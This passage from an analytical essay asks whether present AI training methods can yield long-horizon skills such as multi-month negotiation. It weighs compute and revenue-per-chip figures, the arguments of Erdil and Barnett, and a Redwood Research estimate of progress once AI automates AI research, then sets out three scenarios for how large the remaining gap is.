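Revenue per chip may have risen since Erdil wrote. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic probably had a million or more H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when its annualised revenue was $9 billion, or at most about $9,000 per chip. Annualised revenue reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026. If Anthropic's compute was growing fourfold a year, its revenue per chip more than doubled in those three months. Higher prices for scarce chips may explain part of this, and one quarter at one company is too little to establish a trend.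 But if revenue per chip keeps rising across the industry, Erdil will lose one of his better reasons for expecting AI to stay about as productive per chip as a person.

### The case for present methods

People who expect present methods to suffice can argue that developers will never need long-horizon RL from scratch, because a language model already has most of what a model would have to discover in such training. If that is right, their case doesn't depend on anyone reaching 10³⁸ FLOP. Time horizons on software tasks have grown from minutes to at least 16 hours. Much long work also divides into shorter pieces connected by notes and plans.

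Matthew Barnett, who worked with Erdil on the estimates of what RL tasks cost, argues that games, language and mathematics each looked difficult until someone found a method that improved with scale. He thinks acting sensibly over long tasks could be next, once models have enough basic ability for large-scale RL or self-play to build on. Erdil replies that those successes came in a decade when compute grew by nine orders of magnitude, and that such growth may not be possible again.

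The argument becomes much stronger if AI can take over AI research. That work is largely writing code and running experiments, where feedback is comparatively quick and an agent doesn't have to win a supplier's trust. Developers would then need present methods only to produce a good AI researcher, which could look for better ways for AI to learn everything else. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of about six orders of magnitude of progress in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company. At the recent rate of 15-fold a year, that much progress would take about five years. Six orders of magnitude would more than close the medium-horizon gap of 4.6 and leave about two orders of magnitude of the long-horizon gap.

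This is a serious argument, and the table of years doesn't account for it, because none of the three growth rates allows for such a jump. The argument has two weak points. First, the median of six is one person's judgement about something that has never happened, and it is much too high if Erdil is right that research needs large experiments. Second, progress would have to carry over to skills that are hard to score. An automated researcher can test a new training method on mathematics overnight, but testing whether the method produces a better negotiator over six months requires running six-month negotiations.

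### Three outcomes and their signs

The gap may be small if pretraining supplies most of the skill. A model trained on tasks lasting hours would then start to manage projects lasting weeks, including ones that involve other people, without much practice on whole projects. In the test proposed above, the number of attempts would hardly rise with task length, and the total would stay within the tens of millions of negotiations that the compute for a run like Astra's would allow. The clearest evidence would be that real suppliers remained willing to deal with the agents over several contracts, after learning how the agents bargain. Better scores on self-contained software tasks would be much weaker evidence.

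A moderate gap would close within one or two decades. A remaining gap of eight orders of magnitude, for example, would take 14 years to close if growth slows after 2030 as assumed above. Training on short tasks would carry over only partly to long ones, and each extension of the horizon would take a large but predictable increase in RL compute. Success rates on month-long tasks would rise along regular curves, as they have on mathematics problems, and researchers could measure how fast better algorithms lowered the compute needed. Companies would probably spend a growing share of their RL budgets on long episodes.

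RL from scratch may also stay out of reach on any realistic budget. The number of attempts needed would multiply with the length of the task, or performance would level off regardless of compute, as it did for the standard methods in the robotics tests by Park and colleagues. Agents might keep beating copies of themselves without getting better against people. Developers who wanted a capable long-term negotiator would then need another approach, perhaps recording expert negotiators at work, leaving the long-range planning to human managers, or finding a learning algorithm closer to the brain's. Extra chips would help mainly by letting researchers run more experiments, and when a capable negotiator arrived would depend on when one of those experiments succeeded.
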